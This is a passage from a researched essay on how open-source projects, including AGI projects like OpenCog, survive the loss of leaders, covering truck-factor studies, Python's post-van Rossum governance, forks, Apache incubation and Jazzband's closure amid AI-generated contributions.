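FA is 1 for the person who created the file and 0 for anyone else. DL is the number of changes the developer has made to the file, and AC is the number everyone else has made. The weights come from earlier experiments on how well programmers know code. Creating a file adds as much to the score as making nearly seven changes to it. Other people's changes lower the score, but each one lowers it less than the one before because of the logarithm (ln).

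Suppose Ana creates a file and changes it five times, Ben changes it ten times and Cleo changes it once. Ana scores 4.41, Ben 4.31 and Cleo 2.57. An author must score at least 3.293 and more than three quarters of the highest score, so only Ana and Ben are authors.

In a small project, the truck factor can depend on whether the program stops when exactly half of the files have no author left. Suppose a project has ten files, and Ana is the sole author of five, Ben of three and Cleo of two. Removing Ana leaves exactly half of the files with an author, so the program continues. Removing Ben as well leaves two, so the truck factor is 2. If the program stopped at exactly half, the truck factor would be 1.

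Avelino and colleagues applied the method to 133 popular projects on GitHub. The truck factor was 1 in 34 per cent of them and 2 in another 31 per cent. The Linux kernel had the highest, 57, even without its device drivers. The choice of files can greatly change the result. Homebrew, a program for installing software on Apple computers, had a truck factor of 250 when the analysis included the thousands of short installation recipes its users had contributed, but only 2 without them.

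They then asked the projects' developers about the results. Developers from 58 projects gave a clear answer, and those from 49 of them agreed at least partly that the program had identified the main developers. Several of the others said it gave too much credit to a founder who was no longer active.

The developers were less convinced that losing these people would be serious. Developers from only 30 of 57 projects agreed, even partly, that it would put their project in trouble. Most of those who disagreed said somebody else could take over. Two projects had already lost their only key developer and continued, although some problems in one went unsolved for a long time before another developer offered to maintain it. When Avelino and colleagues asked what would reduce the harm from such a loss, 36 answers mentioned documentation, more than twice as many as mentioned an active community.

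The truck factor measures how concentrated knowledge of the code is. It doesn't measure whether a successor is available, and it leaves out most of a sparkplug's work, since someone who answers every newcomer and raises all the money but writes no code has no effect on it.

AI coding tools make the truck factor harder to interpret. A developer who submits a file written by an AI is counted as knowing it, so a project could have a truck factor of five even if nobody understands its code. *The Impact of Generative AI on Code Expertise Models* (2025) investigates how such code affects these estimates. *TwoStepDemocracy* (2026), a proposal for a more democratic way to develop software, argues that AI makes code plentiful and coordination scarce. People still have to decide which problems matter, which changes to accept and how to reward useful work. If so, a project may come to depend less on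 its leader's programming and more on the jobs the truck factor doesn't measure.

### Who takes over

Three years later, Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues (2019) used the same method in *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* to find out what happens when all of a project's key developers leave. They took the 500 projects with the most stars (a sign of approval from GitHub users) in each of six groups of programming languages, and had 1,932 left after removing unsuitable ones.

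The researchers identified each project's key developers year by year. They counted a developer as having left if their last change came at least a year before the project's most recent one. They counted a project as having survived the loss of all its key developers if someone new later learned enough of the code to become one.

By this measure, 315 projects, or 16 per cent, had lost all their key developers at least once. Of these, 128, or 41 per cent, survived the most recent loss. Half of the 187 that did not survive still received at least 126 more changes, but from people who never became main authors of much of the code.

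In 86 per cent of the recoveries, a single new key developer was responsible. Nearly two thirds of the new key developers arrived within a year of the loss, and few arrived after the third year. In 52 per cent of the surviving projects, all the new key developers had contributed before the loss, much as Push Singh's successors at MIT had already worked on Open Mind. In another 41 per cent, they were all newcomers.

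Avelino and colleagues also surveyed the people who had taken over, and 33 replied. Just over half had taken over because they were using the software, and only five mentioned wanting to stop the project from dying. A project with many users who can program is thus more likely to find a successor, even if none of them feels loyal to its founder.

Of the 29 people who said what had helped them, 12 mentioned friendly and active owners or members, far more than mentioned any technical feature. One said the existing maintainer's responsiveness had been "the key factor". Leaders who answer newcomers may therefore be training their own replacements. The most common obstacles were lack of time and lack of access to the main copy of the code. Some of the people who could have granted access had disappeared. The survey reached only people who had succeeded, so it may understate obstacles that made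 others give up.

A higher truck factor doesn't always protect a project. The Point Cloud Library, which processes three-dimensional images, had six key developers, who all joined in 2011, its first year, and had all left by June 2015. The nonprofit that had supported it stopped updating its website and social media accounts in 2014. Avelino and colleagues don't say why the six left, but several people can leave for the same reason, such as the end of a grant, so six developers may not be six separate safeguards.

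### Popular projects and ordinary ones

Avelino and colleagues chose popular projects to exclude homework and private experiments. This probably makes survival look more common than it is, because a project that never recovered from its leader's early departure had less time to collect stars and so was less likely to be in the sample. They also left out projects that described themselves as unmaintained.

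Suppose 1,000 projects lose their leaders and 100 of them recover. If half of the recovered projects become popular, but only a tenth of the others do, a study of only popular projects will include 50 that recovered and 90 that didn't. The recovery rate in the study will be 36 per cent, although the true rate is 10 per cent.

Nourry, Kondo and colleagues (2024) repeated the study in *Myth* on 36,464 projects. They required only 20 stars, ten contributors and two years of history, and found much worse figures.

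| | Popular projects (2019) | Wider sample (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Projects studied | 1,932 | 36,464 |
| Lost all key developers at least once | 16 per cent | 90 per cent |
| Of these, recovered at least once | not reported | 27 per cent |
| Of these, recovered from the most recent loss | 41 per cent | at most 8 per cent |
| Recoveries that relied on one new developer | 86 per cent | 96 per cent |

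The 8 per cent follows from Nourry and colleagues' counts. A project can lose its key developers again only after finding new ones. The sample contained 10,518 recoveries, but at least 8,052 were followed by another loss, so many of the new developers seem to have left too. At most 2,466 of the 32,689 projects that had lost their key developers had therefore recovered from their latest loss.

Besides popularity, the difference between the samples probably reflects how each study counted departures. The 2019 study counted a developer as having left only if somebody else changed the code at least a year later, so it would not have counted a founder who stopped working on a project that nobody touched again. Nourry and colleagues seem to have counted any developer who was inactive for a year. That would include developers whose projects stopped completely, which raises the number of losses and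 lowers the rate of recovery.

In the paper's data, losing core developers was normal, and 70 per cent of the projects that suffered such a loss did so within their first three years. Most of these projects never found anyone to take over, so the loss was often critical, although the paper's title calls that a myth.

The studies' findings also differ on which projects survive. In the popular sample, projects that survived losing their key developers tended to be younger at the time (about three years old, compared with four for the rest) and had fewer contributors. In the wider sample, the survivors were older and had more contributors. Nourry and colleagues suggest that older projects have had time to build a community and gather users. This matters less among popular projects, which all have plenty of users. A small volunteer AI project is more like those in the wider sample, so its founder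 has good reason to attract users early.

Even the wider sample leaves out most projects. *A Global Author-Identity Map for the World of Code* (2026) covers 189.9 million projects and uses a simpler measure: the smallest number of developers who together made half of a project's changes. That number was one in 96 per cent of projects. The figure was 90 per cent before the study merged names and email addresses belonging to the same person, because a programmer with two addresses had been counted as two people. About 84 per cent of the projects had only ever had one developer, so most had no community to lose. Among those with more than one, roughly four in five still depended on a single person for half of their changes.

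In all these studies, some of the developers counted as having left may only have paused. When Avelino and colleagues tested their rule that a year's absence means someone has left, they found that 18 per cent of key developers had returned after a longer absence. Nourry and colleagues cite an earlier study of 18 projects in which every core developer took at least one break and 45 per cent stopped for a year or more. Those who stopped for that long had a 35 to 55 per cent chance of returning.

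Such pauses may be especially relevant to AGI projects, which often resemble scientific software. *Beyond the Grave* (2026) treats inactive scientific projects as dormant and studies how they revive. *Scientific Open-Source Software Is Less Likely to Become Abandoned* (2025) drew on a catalogue of maintained scientific programs and concluded that such software lasts better than people might expect.

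### What leaders of successful projects did

Studies of departures show how often projects recover, but not which parts of a leader's work helped them succeed in the first place. *Internet Success* (Schweik and English, 2012) examined this on SourceForge, then the largest website for hosting open-source projects. It classified 107,747 projects using data from August 2006. About 35 per cent had stopped before releasing any software and 28 per cent had stopped later. Only 15 per cent achieved lasting success, defined as three releases over at least six months and more than ten downloads. The rest were too new to judge.

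A 2009 survey emailed to about 50,000 SourceForge developers drew more than 1,400 completed responses. The clearest difference between projects that reached a first release and those that didn't was how hard people had worked. Projects reached a release 35 per cent of the time when the respondent had spent less than about an hour and a half a week on them, and 73 per cent of the time when the respondent had spent longer. Each additional weekly hour raised the odds of a release by about 17 per cent.

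Schweik and English also scored each project's leadership. The score covered whether the project had clear goals, a design, a plan for what the software would do, good documentation and a good website, and whether the leader wrote exemplary code and could motivate people with different reasons for taking part. They concluded that leadership helps cause a first release, but the evidence for this was weaker. The score helped separate successful projects from failed ones in one type of analysis, but had no statistically significant effect in their main regression, which also accounted for hours of work.

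The link between leadership and success was stronger after the first release. The leadership score for this stage included hours of work, and each additional point raised the odds of lasting success by about 42 per cent. Among the projects with the lowest scores, 47 had succeeded and 130 had stopped, while among those with the highest, 133 had succeeded and 47 had stopped.

Having one person in charge made much less difference than having a leader who put in the hours and planned the work. Benevolent dictators were the norm in both successful and failed projects, so the results give no reason to think that a project benefits merely because one person has the final word. Developers' education and professional skill didn't distinguish successful projects from failed ones either.

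These results are weaker evidence about leading other people than they may seem, because the project had only one member in 65 per cent of the responses about first releases and 58 per cent of those about later success. Some of these people had users who reported faults or sent in code, but many may have had nobody to lead. Hours worked may matter largely because a program gets finished only if somebody works on it.

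### Do leaders make projects succeed, or does success attract them?

A promising project can make its leader look good. People work longer on software that is already going well, and a growing number of users gives them a reason to improve the documentation and website. Schweik and English tried to address this by asking about the period before the first release. That helps with the order of events, but people were still answering after they knew how their projects had turned out, and those who succeeded may remember having had clearer goals than they did. Even at the start, a founder may have put in more hours because the idea was good.

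Schweik and English acknowledged that, in the case of later success, some of the leadership people reported may have come after the project had succeeded. They also argued that a growing community comes before success. Projects that had released something recently averaged 3.7 fault reports and other requests from users, compared with 2.7 for projects that had stopped and 52 for lasting successes. They inferred that the busier new projects went on to succeed. But these are totals since each project began, and a successful project keeps receiving requests for years, so the figures would look much the same if success brought the users.

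Their interviews with seven geographical software projects show how hard it can be to tell how far a project depends on a leader. The two projects with no designated leader both seemed to be having more difficulty than the others, and one closed. However, developers who knew the closed project blamed its closure on a rival that was simpler to use and was attracting the same contributors.

Departures are hard to interpret for the same reason. A founder may leave because a project is failing, in which case its later decline is weak evidence of the founder's importance. *MALTA* (2026), which proposes a way to judge whether software packages are still maintained, cites studies linking a low truck factor to abandonment. It also cites a survey in which developers' two most common reasons for formally closing projects were that alternatives had overtaken the project and that it had evolved into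 a successor. A project that closes because its successor is better hasn't necessarily failed.

A better test would be a loss unrelated to the condition of the projects affected. The 2020 layoffs at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, came close. Mozilla had been the main sponsor of the programming language Rust, and its staff worked on many of the open-source libraries that Rust programmers use. *Anchor Sponsor Firms in Open Source Software Ecosystems* (2025) compared activity after the layoffs with what earlier trends predicted. Total activity fell, and twenty weeks later the numbers of new projects and new developers were both more than 20 per cent lower than expected. But there was no significant rise in the number of developers leaving or projects closing.

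The layoffs thus seem to have discouraged people from joining without driving out existing members, unlike in the threshold example, where one departure led to others. Rust's libraries already had working code and users who depended on them, as in the version of the example where the group survived. But Mozilla laid off a group of paid staff from a large, established community, so the result may not apply to a young project that loses its only leader.

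## How communities share power and replace their leaders

When a leader leaves, a project needs another good programmer who also has the right to approve changes and settle arguments, and whose decisions the other contributors accept. Open-source projects mostly handle this through one of four structures.

A benevolent dictator has the final word as long as contributors tolerate it. An elected council has similar authority, but only for a fixed term. A foundation is a nonprofit that looks after the names and legal affairs of many projects and sets rules for running them. A cooperative with equal access lets every member change the code of all its projects.

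| Structure | Who may change the code | Who settles disputes | How leadership passes on | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolent dictator | The leader and people the leader trusts | The leader | The leader names a successor, or the contributors choose one or fork the code | Linux |
| Elected council | Members of a core team | The council, if discussion fails | The core team votes at regular intervals | Python since 2019 |
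| Foundation | People each project has accepted as committers | A committee within each project | The committee proposes a new chair and the foundation's board appoints one | Apache |
| Cooperative with equal access | Every member | Project leads, with an administrator as the last resort | The administrator assigns a new project lead | Jazzband |

Real projects mix these structures. Python has an elected council, for example, but a foundation owns its trademarks and raises money for it.

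Projects also change structure over time. *Patterns in the Transition From Founder-Leadership to Community Governance of Open Source* describes how Debian, a free operating system, began moving from founder rule to annual elections in 1997. Django, a toolkit for building websites, went from a single leader to a core team in 2014 and then to an advisory board in 2020. The study also compared the first and latest versions of the written rules of 637 projects. The later versions covered slightly more kinds of role and activity, but their wording was no stricter. In more than half of the projects, both versions dated from the same day, so the growth came from the rest. The study did not measure whether the projects lasted.

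### Python without its benevolent dictator

Guido van Rossum had led Python for about 28 years when he resigned in July 2018. Anyone who wanted a major change to the language wrote a Python Enhancement Proposal, or PEP, and van Rossum either decided on it himself or picked somebody else to decide. PEP 572 would let programmers name a value inside a larger expression. Edge (2018), in *Python post-Guido*, calls the argument over it quite probably the worst in Python's history. The argument filled enormous threads on two mailing lists, and two polls went against the proposal.

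Van Rossum, who had become a co-author of the proposal, got it accepted and then gave up his position. The developer Yury (2018) quoted Van Rossum's email in a reply in *Transfer of power*. In the email, Van Rossum said he never again wanted to fight so hard for a proposal and "find that so many people despise my decisions". He said the others would lose him eventually anyway, mentioning his medical problems and a bus "lurking around the corner". He refused to name a successor and asked whether the others would create a democracy, an anarchy, a dictatorship or a federation.

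The developers first had to decide who could approve a new system of government. Several hoped van Rossum would choose between written proposals, but he wanted to stay out of it. He was president of the Python Software Foundation, and he told them the decision didn't belong to the foundation either. Raymond Hettinger, a core developer, suggested postponing major changes to the language in the meantime.

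The core developers also argued about which voting method to use. Edge (2018) reports in *Python gets a new governance model* that some of them had settled on a method and a deadline at an in-person meeting. Nathaniel Smith objected that they were steamrolling everyone else to make the project look united. The group then changed the method. It also gave every core developer a vote because, according to *An update on Python's governance*, they could not agree on who counted as active.

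Python's core developers had seven proposals to rank. One kept a single leader and another put three people in charge. *PEP 8015* proposed a committee that would decide how decisions were made but would not make them. *The External Council Governance Model* (Dower, 2018) proposed a council that excluded core developers. Łukasz Langa proposed no central authority. Smith and Donald Stufft submitted a late entry, PEP 8016, which proposed an elected steering council of five.

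The developers used the Condorcet method, which compares the options two at a time. If more voters rank A above B than B above A, A wins that contest, and an option that wins all its contests wins the election. Durbin (2018) reported in *Python governance vote (December 2018)* that 62 of the 94 eligible developers voted. The steering council won every contest. It beat the runner-up, Langa's plan, by 40 votes to 22. It beat the single leader by 44 to 15, and the other three voters ranked those two options equally.

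The anonymous ballots that Python (2018) published show a more divided group. Only 18 of the 62 voters put the steering council alone in first place, so it won mainly because most of the others found it acceptable. Eight voters put the single leader alone in first place, but 17 put it last or joint last. Brett Cannon, another core developer, had argued in July that van Rossum gave the language a consistent style that votes on each feature could not. Most voters evidently either disliked having another dictator more than they valued this consistency, or doubted that anyone else could do the job.

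The new system gave the council broad authority but encouraged it to delegate and seek agreement. Several rules limit its power:

- The core team elects a new council after each major release of Python, which then came about every 18 months.
- No more than two of the five members may work for the same company.
- Two-thirds of the core team can remove one member or the whole council.
- Only a two-thirds vote of the core team can change the rules.
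- New members of the core team need two-thirds of the existing members' votes, and the council can expel someone only if four of its five members agree.

The limit on employers addresses Langa's worry that a company employing two members of a three-seat council could take over the design of the language.

In the first election, 69 of 96 eligible people voted. *2019 Steering Council Election Results* (Durbin, 2019) lists van Rossum among the five winners. Barry Warsaw, who had proposed keeping a single leader, also won a seat. Python had gone less than seven months without a final decision-maker. In the election for the 2025 council, 76 of 100 eligible people voted, according to Python's *PEP 8106*. But STAR Voting, a campaign for a different voting method, reports that only six candidates ran for the five seats on the 2026 council, so voters could reject only one.

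Python had advantages that most volunteer projects lack. Its departing leader stayed on as a developer and helped organise the council election, many experienced people were ready to serve, and a list of core developers showed who could vote. Mindpixel's contributors seem to have had no comparable way to choose a successor when Chris McKinstry died. A small project can at least write down who may vote, and how, while its founder is still there to settle arguments about the rules.

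### How the power to fork limits a leader

If contributors cannot vote a leader out, the strength of their threat to fork the project depends on how many people are likely to go with them. The office program LibreOffice is an example of how strong that threat can be.

Sun Microsystems published the code of its office program in 2000 and ran it as a project called OpenOffice.org. Contributors had to share the copyright in their work with Sun. Oracle bought Sun in 2010, and many contributors doubted that it would look after the project. That September, a group of them set up The Document Foundation and released a fork called LibreOffice. They invited Oracle to join and to donate the OpenOffice.org name. Oracle kept the name and asked council members who had joined the foundation to resign from OpenOffice.org's community council.

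Oracle still had the copyrights, the website and a famous name, but it could not make people work on its version. Many of the most active outside contributors moved to LibreOffice, and the major versions of Linux began to include it instead. In April 2011 Oracle said it would stop selling a commercial version, and that June it gave the code and the name to the Apache Software Foundation. Apache OpenOffice kept many users because people knew the name, but for a decade after version 4.1 in 2014 its releases contained little except small fixes. LibreOffice regularly released new features during that time.

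A fork fails when contributors stay with the original project. In 2019 a few people who thought the name of the image editor GIMP was offensive forked it as Glimpse. GIMP's developers didn't join them. The small Glimpse team had to maintain its own version and copy over GIMP's improvements, and it stopped work in 2021 because it had too few contributors. GIMP had lost almost nobody, so its leaders had no reason to give in.

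The power to fork therefore protects a large group that agrees about what is wrong better than a minority. Oracle's critics included people who already knew the code and companies that could pay programmers. Ten volunteers in an AI project may have the same legal right to fork but no realistic way to use it. The threat of people leaving can also protect a leader from a formal vote. In 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, but he returned after most of the staff threatened to follow him.

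### Why control tends to stay with early members

Even if anyone can join a project, its first members may end up running it. In 1911 the sociologist Robert Michels proposed an "iron law of oligarchy" for political parties and similar organisations. He thought that as they grew larger and more complex, a small group of leaders would monopolise power and develop interests of its own.

Shaw and Hill (2014), in *Laboratories of Oligarchy?*, tested this on wikis, websites that their readers can edit. They took 683 of the largest wikis on Wikia, a company that hosted only public wikis written by volunteers. Their data included every edit from Wikia's founding in 2004 until April 2010. They concentrated on administrators, who had formal powers that other contributors lacked, and tested three predictions:

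1. A wiki becomes less likely to appoint new administrators as it grows. Each increase of one log unit in the number of registered contributors, which is growth by a factor of about 2.7, went with odds of a new appointment only 0.81 times as high.
2. Administrators do more of the administrative work. A 1 per cent increase in accounts went with a 3 per cent increase in their administrative edits, after Shaw and Hill allowed for the total amount of such work.
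3. Administrators undo more of the work of experienced contributors. A 1 per cent increase in accounts went with a 5 per cent increase in these reversals, after allowing for how much experienced contributors wrote.

The first result implies that if a wiki had ten times as many contributors, its odds of adding an administrator in a given week would be about 38% lower. Administrators would therefore tend to become a smaller share of the community.

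These are averages, and Shaw and Hill note that some wikis were more democratic than others. Some of the reversed edits may have been bad, and a wiki with good software and clear rules might need few new administrators. But administrators who were only tidying up would have little reason to reverse more and more of experienced members' edits, so the third result is the best evidence that the administrators' wishes had begun to differ from other people's.

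The study didn't examine whether concentrated power made a wiki more likely to fail. It may not, since *Patterns in the Transition* cites research finding that the most successful online gaming communities gave their administrators even more power. *Deconstructing written rules and hierarchy in peer produced software communities* (2022) treats it as an open question whether open-source projects follow the same pattern as wikis.

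Of the five people on Python's first elected council, only Warsaw also served on the 2025 one. The electorate has hardly grown, though, from 94 people in 2018 to 100, and its members decide who else may join. This small group elects the leaders of a language with millions of users. Limiting the vote to core developers makes some sense for a programming language, because they know the code and do the work. In an AI project whose contributors mostly write facts or check data, a similar rule would exclude nearly everyone who had helped.

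### What helped projects in Apache's Incubator

The Apache Software Foundation puts new projects through its Incubator, usually for one to three years. During that time, the projects receive mentors, file regular reports and hold their discussions on public mailing lists. A project graduates if Apache's members judge that its community can govern and sustain itself, and otherwise it retires. Because Apache keeps the emails and code history, researchers can compare the projects that graduated with those that retired.

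Yin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Sustainability Forecasting for Apache Incubator Projects*, studied 176 projects that graduated and 46 that retired. For each month, they recorded who answered whose emails and which developers worked on the same files. They trained a neural network on these records to predict each project's outcome. With eight months of records, it was right 93 per cent of the time. Predicting that every project would graduate would have been right 79 per cent of the time, so the records improved accuracy by only about 14 percentage points.

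Projects were more likely to graduate if a small, focused group wrote the code and a larger, more spread-out group discussed it. Of the 21,328 people in the data, 85 per cent only took part in discussions. They would not count towards a project's truck factor, but they may report faults, answer users' questions or become programmers later. The findings also fit the survey in which people who took over abandoned projects often credited friendly, active members. But a useful program attracts both discussion and programmers, so more discussion may partly be a sign that a project was already doing well.

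Some of the discussion is about rules, such as how many votes a release needs. Yin, Chakraborti and colleagues (*Open Source Software Sustainability*, 2022) trained a language model to find statements about rules in 1.2 million emails from 253 projects. Mentors, committers and other contributors all wrote more of these statements in projects that graduated. These projects' email networks also grew over the first six months, while those of projects that later retired stayed about the same size.

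The model's count of sentences about rules is rough. In a test, about a third of the sentences it identified were not about rules, and it missed about a third of the sentences that were. Members of larger projects also send more email of every kind. Retired projects had relatively more discussion of mentoring, perhaps because their members asked for help when the projects were already in trouble. A founder would have no reason to expect a project to last longer simply because they posted more rules.

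Yin, Zhang and Filkov's *On the Self-Governance and Episodic Changes in Apache Incubator Projects* describes a case in which discussing rules might have helped a project. In late 2018, the number of active developers in OpenWhisk fell from 35 to 17 within a few months. One of them wrote to the mailing list that releases were stuck because too few eligible voters were taking part. Others agreed to report the problem and proposed a regular timetable for releases. The number of developers rose to 28, and OpenWhisk graduated in 2019. The discussion dealt with a specific obstacle and people acted on it, but other things may also have helped.

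What works at Apache may not work elsewhere. In *Multi-Ecosystem Modeling of OSS Project Sustainability*, Ashok, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained similar models on projects from Apache, the Eclipse Foundation and OSGeo, which supports mapping software. Each model did well on projects from its own foundation but much less well on projects from the others. Missing records can also easily distort such work. Of the Eclipse projects with a known outcome, 183 had retired and 194 had graduated, but after the researchers removed those whose code their tool could not collect, 19 retired projects and 142 graduated ones remained.

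Graduation also does not reliably predict how a project will fare years later. Apache OpenOffice graduated in October 2012 and had its last major release of that decade less than two years later. Some projects that retire from the Incubator carry on elsewhere. Mentoring does not save every project either, since the retired projects also had mentors. *Incubation and Beyond* (2025) concludes that Apache's governance alone does not guarantee that a project will last.

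### Jazzband and equal access

Jannis Leidel started Jazzband, a group for Python programmers, because he found it exhausting to maintain open-source software alone. According to the group's own description, anyone who joined could change code, sort through reported problems and accept other people's changes. Programmers could also transfer their existing projects to the group. Leidel called its administrators "roadies".

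The arrangement lasted more than ten years, and equal access didn't prevent Jazzband from maintaining a lot of software. In a retrospective from Jazzband (2026), Leidel counted 3,135 members, 84 projects and 1,312 releases. More than 20 projects created before 2015 were still getting releases in 2025 or 2026, often long after their original programmers had moved on. Seven other active projects had no team, but people could still install them.

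Shared access to code did cause disagreements. One programmer worried that if 800 people could all change his project, none of them would feel responsible for it. Another project left after a member added code without review, including changes that its main programmer had been holding back. Leidel discussed reviews and restrictions with the people involved, but wrote that they never fully resolved the tension between openness and control.

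On 14 March 2026 Leidel announced that Jazzband would close. The first reason in the notice (Jazzband, 2026) is a flood of AI-generated contributions. Leidel wrote that only one in ten AI-generated changes now met projects' standards, and that he could no longer safely give everyone who joined permission to change the code. When Jazzband started, the worst he had expected was that somebody might accept the wrong change by accident.

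In a project run by a benevolent dictator, a maintainer can ignore a bad submission, although somebody still has to spend time reading it. At Jazzband, where members had equal access, the person or program that sent it could join and accept it. Any effective defence, such as a trial period or a second reviewer for newcomers' work, would have made access less equal.

Jazzband also depended on one organiser, and this problem was much older. Members shared the code equally, but only Leidel held the passwords and permissions, so every transfer of a project, choice of a project lead and change of publishing permissions went through him. People had asked about the group's future as early as 2017, and he warned about it in a 2021 speech. Volunteers offered to help but drifted away because, as he admitted, he had not given them a structure to work in. Of 41 projects that received a checklist for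 joining, 13 never finished it. Their members did what they could and then waited for Leidel, sometimes for months.

Jazzband's release system could not support trusted publishing, a newer and safer method that doesn't rely on a stored password. Some projects left because they needed more freedom than the group's setup allowed. One of the best known, django-debug-toolbar, moved in 2024 to Django Commons, a newer group with five administrators. Willison, in *Django Commons*, welcomed that group as a way to look after important Django software beyond its original creators.

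Jazzband could no longer let in everyone on the old terms because of AI-generated contributions. It could have changed the terms instead of closing, but redesigning membership for 3,135 people would have taken time and help, and Leidel had little of either. Five active administrators might have introduced reviews and kept the group going, though without fully equal access. But AI-generated submissions might have overwhelmed even a better-run group. Because Jazzband had both these submissions and too few administrators, its closure doesn't show how long equal access would have lasted with more administrators.

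Projects that restrict access have struggled with AI contributions too. *Regulating the Machine Contributor* (2026) describes how SymPy, a program for algebra, adopted a policy in early 2026 after members complained about poor AI-generated changes. Within weeks an autonomous AI agent submitted a change, and members found that their policy covered only people who used AI. One member proposed an amendment the next day, but the community had not settled the matter by early May. SymPy could carry on meanwhile because outsiders' submissions entered the code only after a maintainer accepted them.

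The closure has been orderly. Jazzband's *Wind-Down Plan* (2026) set aside June to December 2026 for moving projects to new homes, with their history and publishing rights, and early 2027 for archiving the rest. Leidel recommended Django Commons for Django projects but knew of no equivalent for the others. Members always had the legal right to keep using the code, but they needed Leidel to transfer the accounts that only he could control before he left.

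### Handing over to a stranger

An exhausted maintainer may hand a project to the wrong person. Leidel's notice mentions XZ Utils, a set of free file-compression tools included in most versions of Linux. Lasse Collin had maintained it mostly alone for years and told its mailing list that his health limited what he could do. Several people on the list, possibly using fake accounts, complained about delays and pressed him to bring in somebody else. Someone using the name Jia Tan had been contributing useful work since 2021, and Collin gradually gave them more responsibility, including the right to publish releases. In early 2024 Jia Tan published versions with a hidden way for an attacker to break into computers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed it in March, before those versions had reached most users.

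Until then, this would have looked like a successful handover. Most abandoned projects that recover do so through one new developer, often a newcomer. Nearly all such people are presumably honest, and if maintainers refused every stranger, their projects would often die. But two years of good work did not prove that Jia Tan was trustworthy, and Collin had no colleague who could share the decision or check the releases.

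Push Singh's successors at MIT had worked together in person, and Python's core developers had known most of their council candidates for years. A lone maintainer who has never met any of the contributors could ask a foundation or a group like Django Commons to hold the publishing rights, and require two people to approve each release. Having a second approver takes at least one more reliable volunteer, so it is much easier to arrange before the maintainer is worn out.

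## An open licence under one leader: OpenCog

Ben Goertzel has led attempts to build AGI since the late 1990s, first with closed code and later with open code. Comparing the two periods gives some idea of what an open licence changes when the leader stays the same.

### Shares instead of pay

In February 2002, Goertzel asked readers of the SL4 mailing list to help with Novamente, his AGI project (Goertzel 2002, *New Novamente team members sought*). His previous company, Webmind, had as many as 45 people working on an earlier design over three years, but ran out of money and dissolved in April 2001. Novamente had eight people, most of them in Brazil, who spent part of their time on data-mining products to earn a living. They had written about 20 per cent of the system. Goertzel thought they would need another three to five years to finish and test it, or one to two years if five to ten excellent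 people joined.

He gave two reasons for keeping the code closed. Investors were nervous about open source, so he expected to raise more money with proprietary code. Managing an open-source project of this kind would also take a lot of time, which his team didn't have. He didn't mention safety, and he said that enough money could quite likely persuade him to open the project.

Novamente couldn't afford to pay newcomers. It offered them shares in the company and the first claim on paid jobs if funding arrived. The company owned the code and made no significant profit. Applicants had to sign a nondisclosure agreement, spend a couple of months reading and complete a small trial project before they could work on the code. Goertzel thought someone with only five hours a week probably couldn't be useful.

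Several people had tried to join in the previous year, and only one had partly succeeded. Goertzel blamed the difficulty of the ideas and the shortage of people who could afford to work full-time without pay. He also said the team had worked together for four years and communicated so concisely that newcomers found it hard to join in. Eliezer Yudkowsky had predicted in 2001 that an AI project would need a tightly knit team like this. An open licence would have made the nondisclosure agreement unnecessary, but the ideas would have been just as hard and the work just as time-consuming.

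Secrecy also meant that people deciding whether to give up their evenings for the project had to rely largely on Goertzel's word. He acknowledged that nobody outside it knew enough to assess its design.

### What became open in 2008

OpenCog began in 2008 with code from Novamente's AGI software, the Novamente Cognition Engine. LittleSis' *OpenCog Foundation* gives OpenCog's licence as the GNU Affero General Public License, a copyleft licence that also requires anyone who runs a changed version over a network to offer its users the source code.

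The central part of the release was AtomSpace, a database that holds the system's knowledge as a network of connected items. According to *Project details for OpenCog*, the release also included several programs that learn and reason, and CogServer, which runs and schedules such programs. But Novamente's own engine was still proprietary, according to *Ben Goertzel* (2008), a speaker's biography from that September.

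The licence might also have given Novamente a special position. In *OpenCog repositories*, Hart (2008) asked for comments in April on what seemed to be the best plan so far. Contributors would keep the copyright in their code but would also grant copyright to the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, the project's main funder. The institute could then offer the core of OpenCog to Novamente and other companies under proprietary licences, or change the licence for everybody. Goertzel ran Novamente and was the institute's director of research, so he would have had influence on both sides of any deal between them. A copyleft licence can't guarantee that volunteers' work stays on open terms if one organisation has the right to make exceptions.

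Money is the most likely reason Goertzel changed course. OpenCog's *The Open Cognition Project* records that the Singularity Institute began funding a full-time engineer and a part-time AI developer for the project in January 2008. That summer Google supported eleven students, and Novamente contributed staff. Goertzel no longer needed closed code to attract these sponsors, and he had more people to deal with volunteers, so both of his objections from 2002 were weaker. But he may also have come to believe in open development for the reasons he and Joel Pitt gave in their 2012 paper.

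### A closed list for an open project

In October 2008 OpenCog's developers were arguing by email about two branches of the code, "staging" and "main". David Hart, who worked for the Singularity Institute, asked them to continue on a mailing list called opencog-dev. Linas Vepstas, one of the developers, refused to move to what he called a private list, writing, "This is an open-source project, lets conduct it in an open way!" (Vepstas, 2008, *staging and main*).

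In another message from *staging and main* (2008), a developer who signed as J, probably Pitt, confirmed that only members of the development team could subscribe to opencog-dev and admitted to being uneasy about it. Trent Waddington, who had once contributed some code, thought Vepstas was really upset because nobody was working with him. In Waddington's view, Vepstas was trying to make OpenCog do something like an AGI while the others added code that might do something interesting later. J objected that this belittled their efforts.

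To join the team, people had to submit changes and show they could work constructively with the others. Hart pointed out that anyone could publish a separate branch without joining. Alejandro Dubrovsky replied that this didn't help casual contributors. He didn't have time to be a regular developer, but he would have downloaded the code often and fixed small things. He could read old messages on a website but found it painful to follow the project that way. He thought many people in his position could together contribute a significant amount, and that some might become serious developers.

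Goertzel consulted Pitt privately and, two days after Vepstas objected, agreed in *joining opencog-dev* (signed ben g, 2008). In *new developer list*, Hart then announced a replacement list that anyone could join and that would also help newcomers build and run the software.

The critics quickly got what they wanted because Goertzel and Pitt agreed with them. If the two had refused, the critics would have had no vote on the matter. They could have forked the code, but in 2008 a fork would have lacked the developers whom the Singularity Institute and Novamente were paying.

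### Complaints about missing code

Another potential contributor, Louie, downloaded OpenCog in November 2009 and gave up. About a year and a half later, Louie complained in an online discussion that Goertzel was holding back essential parts of Novamente until somebody paid for them, and that the rest would not compile or run.

A self-described leader of OpenCog called the accusations spurious. He said that the developers had released all the major features during 2008 and 2009, as they finished cleaning up the code. He added that Novamente had some interesting unreleased features, but its programmers had written these in a hurry for commercial contracts, and rewriting them would be easier than adapting them. Another developer said that OpenCog needed no proprietary additions and was already better than the Novamente code it had come from.

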